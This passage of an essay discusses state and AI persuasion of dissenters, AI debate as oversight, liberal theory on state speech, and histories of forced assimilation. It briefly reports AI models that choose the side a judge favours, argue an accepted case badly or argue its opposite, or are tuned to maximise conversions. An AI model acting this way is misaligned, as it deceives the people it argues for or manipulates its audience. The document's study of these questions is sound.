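A single AI that explains both A and B is much like the teachers, however fair its summary. Giving the 30 their own AI doesn't quite meet Mill's standard either, because that AI would argue for A if somebody told it to. But Mill accepted a substitute when an important truth has no opponents. He wanted people to imagine some and give them the best arguments a skilful devil's advocate could invent. The town has 30 real opponents, who could tell the AI why they oppose A, correct it when it gets their reasons wrong, and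 speak for themselves when they prefer.

Courts function even when advocates don't believe the case they argue. A barrister, for example, may privately think the client is guilty. In *Professional Responsibility*, a statement on the role of American lawyers, Fuller and Randall (1958) argued that someone who investigates a dispute alone tends to settle too early on a familiar explanation, and that two opposing advocates keep the question open longer.

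In *Gideon v. Wainwright* (1963), the US Supreme Court required states to provide a lawyer for defendants who face serious charges and can't afford one. Clarence Gideon had been convicted of breaking into a pool hall after defending himself, but a jury acquitted him at a retrial where he had a lawyer. American courts require only a reasonably competent defence lawyer, though, not one as good as the prosecutor. The condition for the town is stricter, because a defendant needs only to raise a reasonable doubt, while the 30 have to match a very persuasive opponent.

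### Seven conversations against three

Advocacy can be equal in several ways, and the town could have any of them without the others. Both sides might have the same model, or the same amount of time with the public. They might have a supplier that doesn't decide which positions its model will argue. Residents on both sides might be equally free to decline the conversation.

Suppose both sides use the same model, but the government's AI also handles permits and school places, so it has seven conversations with each resident while the dissenters' AI has three. The ten conversations come in random order, and each converts 48% of the people who disagree with it, the rate at which Hackenburg's AI won over opponents. If a share x of the town supports A, a conversation arguing for A raises that share to x + 0.48(1 − x), and one arguing for B lowers it to x − 0.48x.

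After ten conversations, support for A averages 70%, the same level at which the town started. It would end up at almost the same level if it had started at 10%. The result depends on A's share of the conversations, not on whether A is a good policy.

| Arrangement, starting from 70% support for A | Support for A afterwards |
|---|---|
| Same model, five conversations each | 50% |
| Same model, seven for A and three for B | 70% |
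| Same model, five each in turn, with A always last | 66% |
| Seven for A and three for B, but A's model converts only 34% | About 62% |
| Same model, five each, but the original 70 decline to listen | 85% |

Real people would become harder to convert with repetition, so these figures only illustrate how one form of equality can exist without the others. A much better model doesn't make up for having less than half the contact time, and equal time doesn't remove the advantage of speaking last. *Dynamic Public Opinion* (Chong and Druckman, 2010) found a similar effect in experiments with human-written messages, where most people gave more weight to the recent message when opposing ones came days or weeks apart. In the last row, everyone has the same right to decline, but only the majority uses it, so only the dissenters can change their minds.

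Even the result in the first row isn't neutral, since a majority of 70 disappears even though no one has learned whether A is better. Equal advocacy helps the town choose well only if the better case has some advantage when people hear both.

Contact time is at least fairly easy to police, since a town that wanted equal time for both sides could count the conversations. Velez and colleagues conclude that an AI company would have to persuade people openly to have much effect, and that regulators can deal with open persuasion more easily than hidden persuasion.

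### The Irish divorce referendum

In 1995 the Irish government set aside 500,000 pounds of public money to campaign for a Yes vote in a referendum on allowing divorce. Patricia McKenna, a Green member of the European Parliament, challenged the spending in court. A week before the vote, the Supreme Court ruled in her favour. It held that the government could give the public neutral information and ministers could campaign for Yes, but the government couldn't spend public money on one side. The referendum passed with 50.3% of the vote.

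A similar rule would let the town's government explain A but stop it from using a publicly funded AI to convert the 30. This would make the sides more equal by taking away the stronger side's advocate, whereas the right to counsel gives the weaker side one. The McKenna rule doesn't limit private spending, so a temperance society could still pay for the seven conversations even if the bar owners could afford only three.

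During the same referendum, the national broadcaster, RTÉ, gave political parties their own broadcasts. Since the main parties all supported divorce, the Yes side got about four times as much of this airtime as the No side. Anthony Coughlan, a university lecturer, complained, and in 2000 the Supreme Court held that the allocation had been unfair. The town also has to choose between dividing time by existing support, which gives policy A seven conversations out of ten, and dividing it by side, which gives each policy five.

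The American equal-time rule for broadcasters is weaker. A station that sells time to one candidate must offer rivals the same opportunity, but the rivals must pay for it. Selling both sides in the town the same AI at the same price would give them this kind of equality.

### Who decides what a model will argue?

Suppose both sides can use the best model as much as they like. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that its supplier could still favor one side by deciding which positions the model will argue for. Power would then pass from the users to the supplier.

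Suppliers already make such decisions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks the instructions its models receive, and users and outside developers can't override the company's most basic rules. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* prohibits using the company's products for large-scale campaign messages for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, and its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* also rule out lobbying. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) counts creating campaign content as a legitimate use but bans deceptive campaigns. According to Bernard's *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (2026), xAI had no clear election policy. Bernard also cites a newspaper report that xAI's chatbot, Grok, readily endorses candidates.

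OpenAI's ban applies to both sides but could still favour the majority. If the closing time becomes a ballot measure, neither the dissenters nor the government can use OpenAI's models to argue with every resident, but a government that runs its own AI could use that instead.

Governments can also pressure AI suppliers. Fortune (2025) describes an order by President Trump that stops federal agencies from buying AI that sacrifices accuracy to "ideological agendas", and that names diversity initiatives as a threat to reliable AI. The order covers only what the government buys, but a company that wants government contracts might find it simplest to build one model that satisfies the order and sell it to everybody.

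Barristers in England and Wales follow the "cab-rank rule", which generally obliges them to accept a suitable case whatever they think of the client. AI suppliers could take on a similar duty to argue for lawful political positions. The duty would be hard to enforce, because a model can accept a case and then argue it badly, or argue the opposite, as GPT-5.2 mostly did in Costello's last experiment. A dissenter would want to know if her advocate was doing this, even though it may be welcome when the case is for a conspiracy theory.

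Models can argue more persuasively for one side even when they agree to argue for both. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) recorded which side four models took on 145 moral dilemmas and contested questions, then had them debate before an AI judge. The models were more persuasive when they defended the side they already favoured, but another AI rated their arguments for the opposite side higher in quality. When the models could choose a side, they tended to pick the one the judge seemed likely to favour, so an AI that could choose its position in the town might well choose the majority's.

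Anthropic trains its models to treat political viewpoints with equal depth, and two of them scored 95% and 96% on its own test of this in 2026. But a model could treat two policies with equal depth and still be more persuasive for one of them. The town could measure persuasiveness by counting how many people the model converts to each policy. A difference would be hard to interpret, because the model might be arguing less well for policy B than it could, or B might be harder to defend.

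### Hearing both sides

Most experiments on AI persuasion let each person hear only one side. In the American part of Lin's election study, more than 2,300 people each talked to a chatbot supporting either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, voters on both sides moved towards the candidate they opposed, by almost four points in one direction and about 2.3 in the other. A chatbot that supported a voter's own candidate had little effect. These results can't simply be added together to predict that someone who heard both chatbots would still drift towards the other side, because her own side's chatbot could then rebut the other's claims.

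Researchers know more about debates over factual questions, because they study debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems more knowledgeable than themselves. Two AIs argue for opposite answers, and a person decides between them. Researchers usually compare this with a single AI adviser that argues for one answer, which is right half the time.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024), people answered questions about stories that only the AIs could read. They chose the right answer 60% of the time unaided, 78% with one AI adviser and 88% after two AIs debated. In separate tests, AI judges became less accurate when the lone adviser was more persuasive, but more accurate when both debaters were. If people respond the same way, an opposing advocate becomes more valuable as AI gets better at persuasion. But these debaters could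 support their answers with quotations that a program checked against the story, and most political arguments have no such text to settle them.

Later experiments used questions people already had beliefs about. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics on disputed claims about the disease. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single adviser lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. When the adviser argued against a correct answer, people abandoned it about half the time.

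The two debaters partly cancelled each other out, since fewer people changed their answers than after talking to one adviser. But they also informed people, since the changes people made were more often in the right direction. Debate's advantage over a single adviser was clear among people with mainstream views, but among sceptics it was small enough to be due to chance. Mill expected something like this, because he thought open argument often makes committed partisans worse and mainly benefits calmer bystanders.

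Better models haven't made people reliable judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 debated unfamiliar developments in science and technology. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a real improvement but not much better than tossing a coin. Accuracy didn't improve with a single adviser. Combining people's separate judgements by majority vote worked better, raising accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%. Discussing the debate together afterwards added nothing. This slightly favours letting the town's residents hear both advocates and then vote privately, without pressing them to agree.

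Nobody seems to have tested whether a population would find debates between AI advocates informative or exhausting. Rahman's participants each judged about nine debates, spending roughly 11 minutes on each, but they were paid. The experiments also measured accuracy, so they needed questions with right answers. They can't show how two good advocates would affect someone deciding a question without one, such as how much a quiet street is worth.

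### Giving false views a lawyer

One objection is that equal advocacy gives false views equal standing. *Balance as Bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) found that just over half of a sample of climate articles in leading American newspapers gave roughly equal attention to human and natural causes of global warming. Readers could easily have concluded that scientists were evenly divided.

The debate experiments partly answer this question. One AI always defended the false answer, with the same model and word count as its opponent, and people still became more accurate on average. But many of them started out wrong. Where nearly everyone is already right, a debate can correct few mistakes and could lead many people to abandon correct beliefs. Rahman's participants with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates.

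True claims may also have less of an advantage when AI argues for them. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, persuaders did better when they argued for true claims than for false ones, but the difference was smaller for AI than for humans. The researchers suggest it may shrink further as AI becomes more persuasive.

The town can give both sides an advocate without telling residents that the evidence is equal. If nine of ten studies find that earlier closing reduces fights, both AIs should have to say so. The dissenters' AI can then argue that the tenth study is better or that the benefits of staying open late outweigh a few more fights. A neutral source would help too. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave some California voters a chatbot that drew on the state's official guide to the 2024 ballot measures. Those voters answered in-depth questions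 about the measures better than people who used an ordinary digital guide.

### People who don't want to argue

Suppose one of the 30 is a retired postman who likes to meet his friends at eleven and doesn't want to discuss it. If he is given an advocate, he has two AIs to deal with. If each conversation lasts 14 minutes, as Hackenburg's typically did, ten of them will take two hours and 20 minutes. He may also be bad at explaining why his evenings matter to him, and even if a brilliant advocate explains it for him, he may still feel that the argument has nothing to do with him.

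A second AI could privately warn the postman about manipulation instead of arguing for him. Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Wardens* that such warnings cut a manipulative chatbot's success rate from 65.4% to 30.4%, but also made people somewhat warier of honest advice. The postman would still have to sit through the conversation.

Criminal courts protect people like the postman better. An American defendant can refuse a lawyer and say nothing, and the prosecution still has to prove its case. The jury may not treat the silence as evidence of guilt. Under a similar rule in the town, the postman could get his permits without talking to either AI, and nobody could take his silence for agreement. He would count as an opponent of A until he said otherwise, even if he never gave a reason.

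## May a liberal state argue its citizens out of illiberal views?

Some dissent threatens other people's rights, unlike the retired postman's wish to meet his friends at eleven. Suppose Graham, a plumber in the town, believes citizens born abroad should not have the vote. He has never harmed or threatened anyone, but if enough people agreed with him, some of his neighbours would lose a basic right. Liberals, in the philosophical sense, want the state to treat all its citizens as free and equal. They mostly agree that the state shouldn't jail Graham for his opinion, but they disagree about whether it may try to talk him out of it.

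### The magistrate's arguments

John Locke's *A Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689) addresses a religious version of this question. The law of his time punished people for worshipping outside the established church, and many clergymen hoped this would bring them to the true faith. Locke replied that confiscating a man's property or torturing him cannot change what he believes. The magistrate, meaning the civil ruler, may still reason with him, since it is "one thing to press with arguments, another with penalties". But Locke added that everyone shares this permission, so the magistrate may argue with a dissenter as any good neighbour might. A state with an AI could hold the dissenter's tax records and talk to a million people in one evening, which a neighbour can't do, so it isn't obvious that the permission covers such a state.

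Jonas Proast, an Oxford clergyman, found a gap in Locke's argument. In *A Third Letter concerning Toleration* (1691), he defended his claim that force can help "indirectly and at a distance". He argued that moderate penalties can't put a belief into someone's head, but they can make him consider arguments he has been ignoring, which may then convince him. A resident who has to talk to the AI before he can get a building permit is in roughly the position Proast recommended. Locke answered in *A third letter for toleration* (1692) that penalties produce only outward conformity, because there is "nothing easier, than to profess in Words". This is still a good objection to making permit applicants talk to the AI.

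The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (1988), in *Locke, Toleration and the Rationality of Persecution*, gave Proast's point a modern form. Nobody can believe something on command, but beliefs depend on what people read and hear, and a state can control that by force, for example by banning heretical books or making people study orthodox ones. Waldron therefore called Locke's argument "inadequate and unconvincing". *Lockean toleration and the victim's perspective* defends Locke by interpreting his argument as a psychological claim that victims of persecution react against it. This is plausible, but an AI that Graham enjoyed talking to might not provoke that reaction.

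If the only reason not to force beliefs on people is that force doesn't work, dissenters have no protection against a method that does. According to Tate, Locke abandoned this argument in his reply to Proast, although he had other arguments against force. Graham needs a rule that protects him even from a persuader who is likely to succeed.

### Protecting an opinion while opposing it

In *When the State Speaks, What Should It Say?* (2010; expanded into a book in 2012), the political theorist Corey Brettschneider argues that the state should protect hateful opinions from punishment but also criticise them in its own voice. He calls this democratic persuasion. He thinks that countries that ban hate speech deny citizens the freedom to form their own political views, while a state that stays silent fails to defend the equality on which its legitimacy rests.

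His reason for protecting Graham comes from the philosopher John Rawls. Citizens have the capacity to develop their own sense of justice and their own idea of a good life. A state that let some citizens exercise these capacities but silenced others would not treat them as equals. It would also fail to respect the people who disagree with Graham, because they can freely accept equality only if they could have rejected it.

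Graham is free to say that foreign-born citizens should not vote. The state protects his right to say so because it respects him as a free and equal citizen, and he would deny foreign-born citizens that same respect. If the state protects his speech and says nothing else, people may conclude that it doesn't object to his opinion. Most people accept that a law has to be public to be legitimate. Brettschneider argues that the reasons behind the law must be public too, so the state has a duty to explain why Graham's opinion conflicts with the principle that protects it.

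His legal example is *Virginia v. Black* (2003), in which the US Supreme Court distinguished burning a cross to intimidate particular people, which the state may punish, from burning one at a rally to express an ideology. He thinks the Court should protect the second act and explain why it is an affront to equal citizenship. Legislators and ordinary officials have the same duty, which they carry out when they celebrate Martin Luther King Day, teach the history of civil rights as a struggle for equality, or question a Supreme Court nominee about his membership of a club that opposed admitting women and black students to Princeton.

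Brettschneider argues that the state may not try to change minds by any method that violates fundamental rights such as freedom of expression, conscience or association. In particular, it may not use coercion, which he defines as threatening a sanction or punishment to prohibit an action, expression or belief. Officials can therefore denounce the Ku Klux Klan but can't ban its meetings.

He also limits the state to challenging beliefs that are openly hostile to free and equal citizenship or can't plausibly be reconciled with it. A man who never pays for dinner treats his friend unequally, but the state may not try to persuade him to pay, because he hasn't denied that his friend is an equal citizen.

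### When the state withdraws its money

Critics attack Brettschneider's theory most for counting spending as a form of state expression. In *Bob Jones University v. United States* (1983), the Supreme Court allowed the tax authorities to deny tax-exempt status to a university that banned interracial dating. Brettschneider thinks this was right because the university could go on defending its rule but had no claim to public support while it did so.

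To the university, losing its tax exemption could look very much like a punishment. If a town told a club to change its views or lose an exemption worth £2,000 a year, the club would face the same choice as if the town fined it £2,000 a year for those views. Brettschneider replies that a fine, such as a parking fine, is meant to stop people from doing something, while the loss of a subsidy leaves them free to choose. Paul Billingham, in *State Speech as a Response to Hate Speech* (2019), points out that a driver is also free to park and pay the fine. The important similarity is that the state threatens a cost to keep someone from choosing an option. Billingham also notes Brettschneider's concession that taxing individuals differently for their opinions would be coercive, and finds no good reason to treat groups otherwise.

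Alexander (2017), in *Brettschneider and democratic persuasion*, goes further and argues that even the state's own speech is indirectly coercive, because opponents pay for it through their taxes. This argument seems too broad to be much use. Graham's taxes also pay for judges whose rulings he dislikes, and nobody thinks the judges should therefore keep quiet. The objection to withdrawing money is better because whether a group loses money depends on what it believes.

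American courts treat the government's own speech differently from private speech that it subsidises. *Symmetry and Speech* (2026) explains that under the government speech doctrine, the government may choose its own message and pay others to deliver it. It can fund a campaign against smoking without funding one that promotes it. But when it offers a benefit broadly to private speakers, it may not discriminate by viewpoint. In *Speiser v. Randall* (1958), the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that denied a property tax exemption to people who advocated overthrowing the government, reasoning that this amounted to fining them for their speech.

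*Symmetry and Speech* applies the same reasoning to charities. More than 1.5 million American organisations had charitable tax exemption in 2023, including groups on both sides of the disputes over guns and abortion. Officials refused only 72 of 91,981 applications in 2018. The government can hardly be endorsing all these groups by exempting them, so withholding exemption because of a group's viewpoint would be unconstitutional. This rule would protect Harvard, whose exemption President Trump threatened in 2025, and also a group that many people accuse of hate speech. The tax authorities have rarely used the *Bob Jones* rule except against racial discrimination in education, so the case is weak support for withdrawing exemptions more widely.

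Brettschneider thinks American courts are too neutral, both when they make the government subsidise some views it should oppose and when they hardly restrict what it says for itself. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court let the government stop federally funded clinics from telling patients about their right to an abortion. He objects that hiding information about a legal right treats citizens as unable to make their own decisions. His substance limit therefore forbids some messages that American law allows.

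### How far equality reaches

Graham's opinion is an easy case for the substance limit because the vote is a basic right of citizenship. Billingham shows that other cases are harder. The Christian Legal Society, an association of lawyers and law students, required its members to renounce sex outside marriage between a man and a woman. A public law school refused to recognise the society's student group, and the Supreme Court upheld the refusal in 2010. Brettschneider agrees with the result because he thinks the rule denied the equal status of gay citizens. The society could answer that it was judging conduct, that the rule applied to unmarried heterosexuals too, and that it did not want to take away anyone's legal rights.

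Billingham claims only that these answers are plausible, but that should be enough to pass the test, as it is in other cases. Brettschneider exempts the Catholic Church's male-only priesthood, for example, because a church can refuse to ordain women without denying their equal status in society. The state would therefore have to make fine judgements about what religious doctrines imply, and it would probably make many of them badly.

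Brettschneider would allow a public school to fire a teacher who belongs to the Klan, even if the teacher expressed racist views only outside school. Billingham worries that the same reasoning would also justify firing a teacher who believes wives should stay at home but treats boys and girls equally in class. About 15% of American employees worked in the public sector in 2015, so excluding people with such views from it would close many jobs to them. Billingham also expects religious groups that the state criticizes to withdraw into their own schools and charities, and perhaps to become more hostile.

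He would keep democratic persuasion but restrict it to people who reject a minimal form of equal citizenship, including equal protection of basic liberties and the right to vote. The state could still try to persuade Graham, but not the Christian Legal Society. This is less ambitious than Brettschneider's proposal, but that seems acceptable given that the state's definition of equality is likely to keep expanding.

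### Leaving Graham alone

Some liberals would rather the state said nothing about Graham's opinion. *Government Endorsement* (2013) describes positions ranging from strict neutrality to almost no limits on the state taking sides in debates over social policy. A strictly neutral state could count foreign-born citizens' votes and prosecute anyone who obstructed those voters, without commenting on the view that they shouldn't have the vote. Its officials would never have to decide which churches were sexist. But the state already took a position when it gave those citizens the vote, and it is hard to see why it shouldn't explain that position when somebody attacks it.

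Rawls was more concerned with keeping institutions safe. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he wrote that a democracy has to contain doctrines that reject its freedoms, "like war and disease", so that they don't overturn political justice. Aiming only for containment gives the state a reason to stop. If only two people in the town share Graham's view and the constitution protects everyone's vote, he is already contained and nobody needs to convert him. An AI that gains a point for every satisfied resident has no such reason to stop. But containment can be harsher than argument. Billingham cites Jonathan Quong's view that nobody has a right to act unreasonably, so a state may sometimes restrict hate speech.

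In a 1998 defence of what he called the "moderate hegemony of liberalism", Stephen Macedo argued that liberal institutions shape people's characters whether or not officials make speeches. Graham may serve on a jury with foreign-born citizens, work for some of them and lose an election to a candidate they supported. After 20 years of this he may find his old opinion embarrassing. Macedo thinks liberals should welcome such influences and admit that they depend on them. Public schools are among the strongest of these influences, though states have also used compulsory schooling to assimilate minorities. Ordinary civic life is at least visible, and it shapes the majority as well as Graham.

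Someone could also argue from Graham's own beliefs. Rawls called this reasoning from conjecture, and Micah Schwartzman defended it in 2012. If Graham is a devout Christian, a neighbour who isn't could point to the biblical command to treat a foreigner like the native-born and ask how he reconciles it with his view of voting. To do this honestly, she has to tell him that she doesn't share his faith, and she has to believe that her reading is fair.

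Gabriele Badano and Alasia Nuti doubt that this would persuade many people. In *The Limits of Conjecture* (2020), they considered efforts to stop Muslims at risk of radicalisation from turning against liberal democracy. They argue that few people can do this kind of reasoning well, that sincere believers can interpret a doctrine differently, and that the method neglects other causes of hostility. An AI could learn the relevant scriptures, which solves part of the first problem, but that wouldn't earn it a believer's trust. A Bible verse also may not persuade Graham if his real grievance is that he lost a contract to a foreign-born plumber.

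### A private chatbot for every illiberal citizen

Suppose the state uses a chatbot to change the minds of Graham and every other citizen who denies equal citizenship. The chatbot talks to each of them privately and tailors its arguments to that person. The substance limit allows this, even in Billingham's narrower version.

The means limit seems to allow it too, because conversation isn't a threat. Brettschneider's definition of coercion would probably even let the state make Graham talk to the chatbot before renewing his plumber's licence. As in Proast's method, the sanction would apply to skipping the conversation, not to keeping his opinion, so he could renew the licence and go on believing what he liked. Brettschneider would presumably dislike this requirement, since he opposes making pupils pledge allegiance and insists that citizens must be free to reject the state's case. He could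 appeal to freedom of conscience, which his means limit and human rights law both protect. That freedom also raises a problem before the first conversation, because the state has to find out who holds Graham's opinion.

*The Limits of Democratic Persuasion* (Carl Fox, 2016) examines what the 2012 book permits. The state may use emotion and rhetoric if they are truthful and come with reasons. It may not use mockery, subliminal methods or propaganda that avoids reasons. All else being equal, it should choose the more convincing way of expressing its values. This last rule is sensible advice for a speechwriter, but for an AI that can test thousands of appeals on thousands of people, it is close to an instruction to maximise conversions.

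Fox proposes a third limit to protect autonomy. The state may use emotional appeals and similar devices only to make citizens notice relevant considerations they might otherwise miss, not to drive them towards a conclusion. If Graham had never thought about who would lose the vote, the chatbot could tell him about a foreign-born nurse who has worked in the town for 30 years. But choosing her story because it makes men his age cry would break the limit. Fox admits that the limit depends on the persuader's intentions, which are hard to establish in an AI. Auditors could instead check what the developers rewarded. A chatbot rewarded for how many people it converts would break the limit even if every story it told was true.

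Even a chatbot that kept all these rules would lose much of what makes state speech acceptable. When the mayor publicly explains why foreign-born citizens have the vote, those citizens hear that the town is on their side, but they learn nothing from a chatbot's private conversation with Graham in his kitchen. Brettschneider argues that the state has a duty to make its reasons public, and he says that court judgments should address other citizens as well as hate groups. The chatbot might therefore convert Graham without fulfilling the state's duty. Brettschneider also suggests that when people hold some discriminatory opinions alongside democratic ones, a general explanation of the reasons for rights may be better than direct confrontation.

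Publishing every transcript would restore publicity but expose Graham's opinions. It would also produce more material than anyone could check. A million 14-minute conversations last about 233,000 hours, and a reviewer who followed them at normal speed for 1,600 hours a year would need 146 years. Reviewing an anonymous random sample is more practical. A sample of 1,000 would almost certainly include a tactic that the chatbot used in 1% of its conversations, but would have less than a 10% chance of including one used in one conversation out of 10,000, which would still affect 100 people.

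The state would also no longer have a single message. The chatbot could tell Graham that Christianity requires equal votes, tell an atheist that religion should have nothing to do with it, and tell a third person that excluding foreign-born voters would lower house prices. A mayor who made all three arguments would have to explain why they differed. A published list of permitted reasons would fix this if the chatbot could vary only its wording and examples, but the chatbot would then have to give up most reasoning from conjecture, which starts from each person's own beliefs. Perhaps it should give that up, because Billingham thinks his objection to the state judging theology may also apply to conjecture, and it would be strange for a liberal state to run a chatbot that taught every believer what their faith really meant.

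Graham's ability to answer in public is easier to restore. If he writes to the newspaper about the mayor's speech, other people can join in, and some may notice a weakness in her argument. A chatbot could at least send his unanswered objections, without his name, to an official who had to publish a reply. Brettschneider can consistently demand this, along with the published reasons and the audits, because he wants citizens to know and judge the reasons for their rights. The state would end up with a public adviser that anyone could question or ignore, and it would probably convert fewer people than the private version.

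### When the majority only wants the bars to close

Now suppose the 70 forget about Graham and want the AI to convert the 30 who oppose closing the bars at ten. The means might be the same, but the substance limit rules the campaign out, because someone who wants to drink until one doesn't deny that the neighbours are free and equal citizens.

Brettschneider applies the limit even to disputes about equality itself. Some people think equal citizenship requires affirmative action, which gives disadvantaged groups some preference in jobs or college places, while others think it requires colour-blind selection. He considers both interpretations plausible, so the state may not condemn either in its own name. He also says a school may not fire a teacher for criticising its budget, because the budget has nothing to do with equal citizenship. The same is true of the closing time and Clara's pacifism,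 however much the town wants its weapons factory.

Brettschneider leaves open whether the state may say things that equal citizenship neither requires nor forbids, such as warnings about smoking and trans fats, and the town might try to use this exception. On that basis it could publish figures on late-night injuries for everybody to read, and the politicians who favour A could argue for it as their own opinion. But the exception would have to be much broader to cover a machine that sought out the 30 and kept talking until they wanted A. American government speech doctrine has no comparable limit on the substance of what a government says, so any restraint on an American town that wanted to run the campaign would have to come from somewhere else.

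The 70 could also redescribe their preference by saying that families near the bars have an equal right to sleep, and that anyone who opposes A is denying it. Billingham's minimal definition rules this out, since the 30 don't want to take away anybody's vote or legal protection. Somebody still has to apply the definition, and an AI that takes its goals from the majority is a poor choice. If the 70 decided that people who drink after ten should lose the vote, Brettschneider's theory would require the state to argue with the 70.

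## What happened when states assimilated minorities through schools and mass media?

Few governments have kept to limits like Brettschneider's. From the nineteenth century onwards, many tried to merge linguistic and ethnic minorities, such as speakers of Breton, Sámi and Cree, into a single nation, although most of these people had never denied anyone's equality. Assimilation is the process by which a minority takes on the majority's language, customs or beliefs and loses its own. It is probably the closest precedent for converting a whole group of dissenters, and some cases are old enough that the converts' great-grandchildren can judge the result.

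Assimilation ranges from attraction, where people adopt the majority's ways to get something they want, to force, where the state leaves them no choice. What a family could lose by refusing roughly indicates where a case falls on this range.

| Case | Main method | What a family could lose by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| United States after the First World War | Bans on German in elementary schools | Little, because parents could still teach German at home |
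| France from 1833 | Schools that taught in French, compulsory from 1882 | Jobs that required French, and a child's dignity in class |
| China since 2020 | Mandarin as the main language of schooling | Teaching in their own language, and sometimes a job or their liberty if they protested |
| Norway from the mid-nineteenth century | Boarding schools that forbade Sámi and Kven | Years with their children, and the chance to buy state land |
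| Canada from the 1880s | Residential schools, mostly run by churches | The children themselves, plus a fine or jail |

### The cow in the classroom

In 1794 the revolutionary priest Henri Grégoire estimated that only three million of France's 29 million people could speak French. *Peasants into Frenchmen* (Weber 1976), the classic history of how this changed, places the main change between 1870 and 1914 and attributes much of it to roads and railways as well as schools. Officials were open about what they wanted from schooling. An anonymous writer of 1861 thought that instructing the people meant "to condition them to understand and appreciate the beneficence of the government" (quoted in Weber, reproduced in Econlib 2013). If a government later cited those pupils' approval as its right to rule, its argument would be circular in the way Bernard Williams objected to, because its schools were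 meant to produce that approval.

Blanc and Kubo (2023), in *French*, measured how the schools affected the language people spoke. An 1833 law required every municipality with more than 500 inhabitants to open a primary school for boys. Teachers had to teach in French from state-approved textbooks, and inspectors checked that they did. By 1863, only 92 of 65,338 public primary schools taught in a local language. A village of 490 people is otherwise much like a village of 510, so a sudden difference between places just below and just above the cutoff is probably due to the law. Economists call this kind of comparison a regression discontinuity design.

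To measure the difference, Blanc and Kubo used a survey from around 1900. Edmond Edmont, a linguist's assistant, had spent four years travelling the country and recording how people in each place pronounced 1,920 words and expressions. The economists took 50 everyday words and counted how many sounds they would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the local version into the one used near Paris. They then divided that count by the length of the longer word. Going by spelling, the south-western word for sky, *ceu*, needs two changes to become *ciel*, which has four letters, so its distance from French is 2/4, or 0.5.

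Speech in places just above the cutoff was about 0.1 closer to French, or roughly 20% closer than it would have been without the law. This estimate depends on only 60 to 141 municipalities, and in one version the plausible range runs from 11% to 34%. The same towns also had to follow a new rule against relatives sitting together on the council, but that rule seems unlikely to have affected how people spoke.

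Parents didn't have to send their children to these schools until 1882, and Edmont recorded everyday speech, not what pupils recited in class. Blanc and Kubo therefore conclude that people really adopted French. In a later version, *The Making of France* (2026), they attribute this success to educated elites and to families who wanted schooling.

Brittany's schools also used humiliation. A child caught speaking Breton had to carry an object, often called "the cow", and could get rid of it only by catching another child speaking it. The teacher often punished whoever had the object at the end of the day. The sociologist Rozenn Milin argues that the resulting shame explains why Breton speakers stopped teaching the language to their children after the Second World War.

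Le Bihan (2025) is only partly convinced by Milin's book in his review, *Bretagne, une extinction linguistique*. The object appears in 266 (43%) of her testimonies from Lower Brittany, but Milin admits that her sample exaggerates how common it was. Le Bihan also thinks she underrates the practical reasons for giving up Breton. Lower Brittany had too many people for its farms and very little industry, so young people had to emigrate or find office and government jobs, and they needed French for either. He thinks many parents judged rationally that Breton would be no use to their children.

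The same parent could have felt both the shame and the ambition. One of Milin's witnesses described a father who beat his son in the school yard in 1949, in front of the teacher and the other pupils, while shouting insults in Breton. He was punishing the boy for not speaking French, which the school required.

The French state may not have needed to assimilate minorities to win their loyalty. *Peasants Into Frenchmen?* (Baycroft, 1995) tested Weber's account on the Flemish speakers of northern France. French spread among them in two surges, before 1860 and after 1945. They became loyal to France between the two, several decades before most gave up their own language and customs.

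### Norwegianisation

In the mid-nineteenth century, Norway adopted a policy of assimilating the Sámi, the indigenous people of northern Scandinavia, and the Kven, a minority descended from Finnish-speaking settlers. In 1898, it instructed teachers to use Sámi or Kven only where strictly necessary. A 1902 law restricted sales of state land in Finnmark, the northernmost county, to buyers who could speak, read and write Norwegian. According to Eye on the Arctic's *Norway truth commission details country's dark history of assimilation* (2023), state boarding schools forbade the minority languages, and the authorities repeatedly moved whole villages by force.

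The Norwegian parliament set up a truth and reconciliation commission in 2018 to investigate the policy and its effects. The commission drew partly on interviews with more than 760 people, as *Commission slams Norway indigenous assimilation record* reports, and delivered its findings in June 2023. International Law Observer's *The Norwegian Truth and Reconciliation Commission's Report* (2025) quotes the central one, that the state "committed an injustice against the Sámi, Kven and Forest Finn populations". (The Forest Finns are another Finnish-descended minority, whom parliament added to the inquiry in 2019.)

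The commission also found that Norwegianisation "did not stop" when the state abandoned it. Historians date the end of the official policy to between the mid-1950s and the 1960s, although *Conceptualizing the legitimacy of non-transitional truth commissions* notes that the last residential school for Sámi children did not close until 1996. Assimilation can also continue without officials. A woman whose teachers had forbidden her to speak Sámi might speak Norwegian to her children, who would then have no Sámi to pass on even if their school welcomed it.

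### Taking the children

Canada's residential schools were among the more coercive assimilation programs. The government funded them, churches ran most of them, and at least 150,000 First Nations, Inuit and Métis children attended them between the 1880s and the 1990s. From 1920 the law let officials compel attendance, and parents who kept their children at home risked a fine or jail.

In *Honouring the truth, reconciling for the future* (2015), the Truth and Reconciliation Commission of Canada concluded that the government separated children from their parents "primarily to break their link to their culture and identity", not to educate them. The Commission called this policy cultural genocide, which means destroying the structures and practices that let a group continue as a group. The wider aim was to make Aboriginal peoples "cease to exist as distinct legal, social, cultural, religious,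 and racial entities", according to a passage reproduced in Alberta Native News' *Summary of the Final Report of the Truth and Reconciliation Commission*.

Staff physically and sexually abused many of the children. The commission counted more than 3,200 deaths, and its chair, Murray Sinclair, told CBC News that he thought the real number was much higher.

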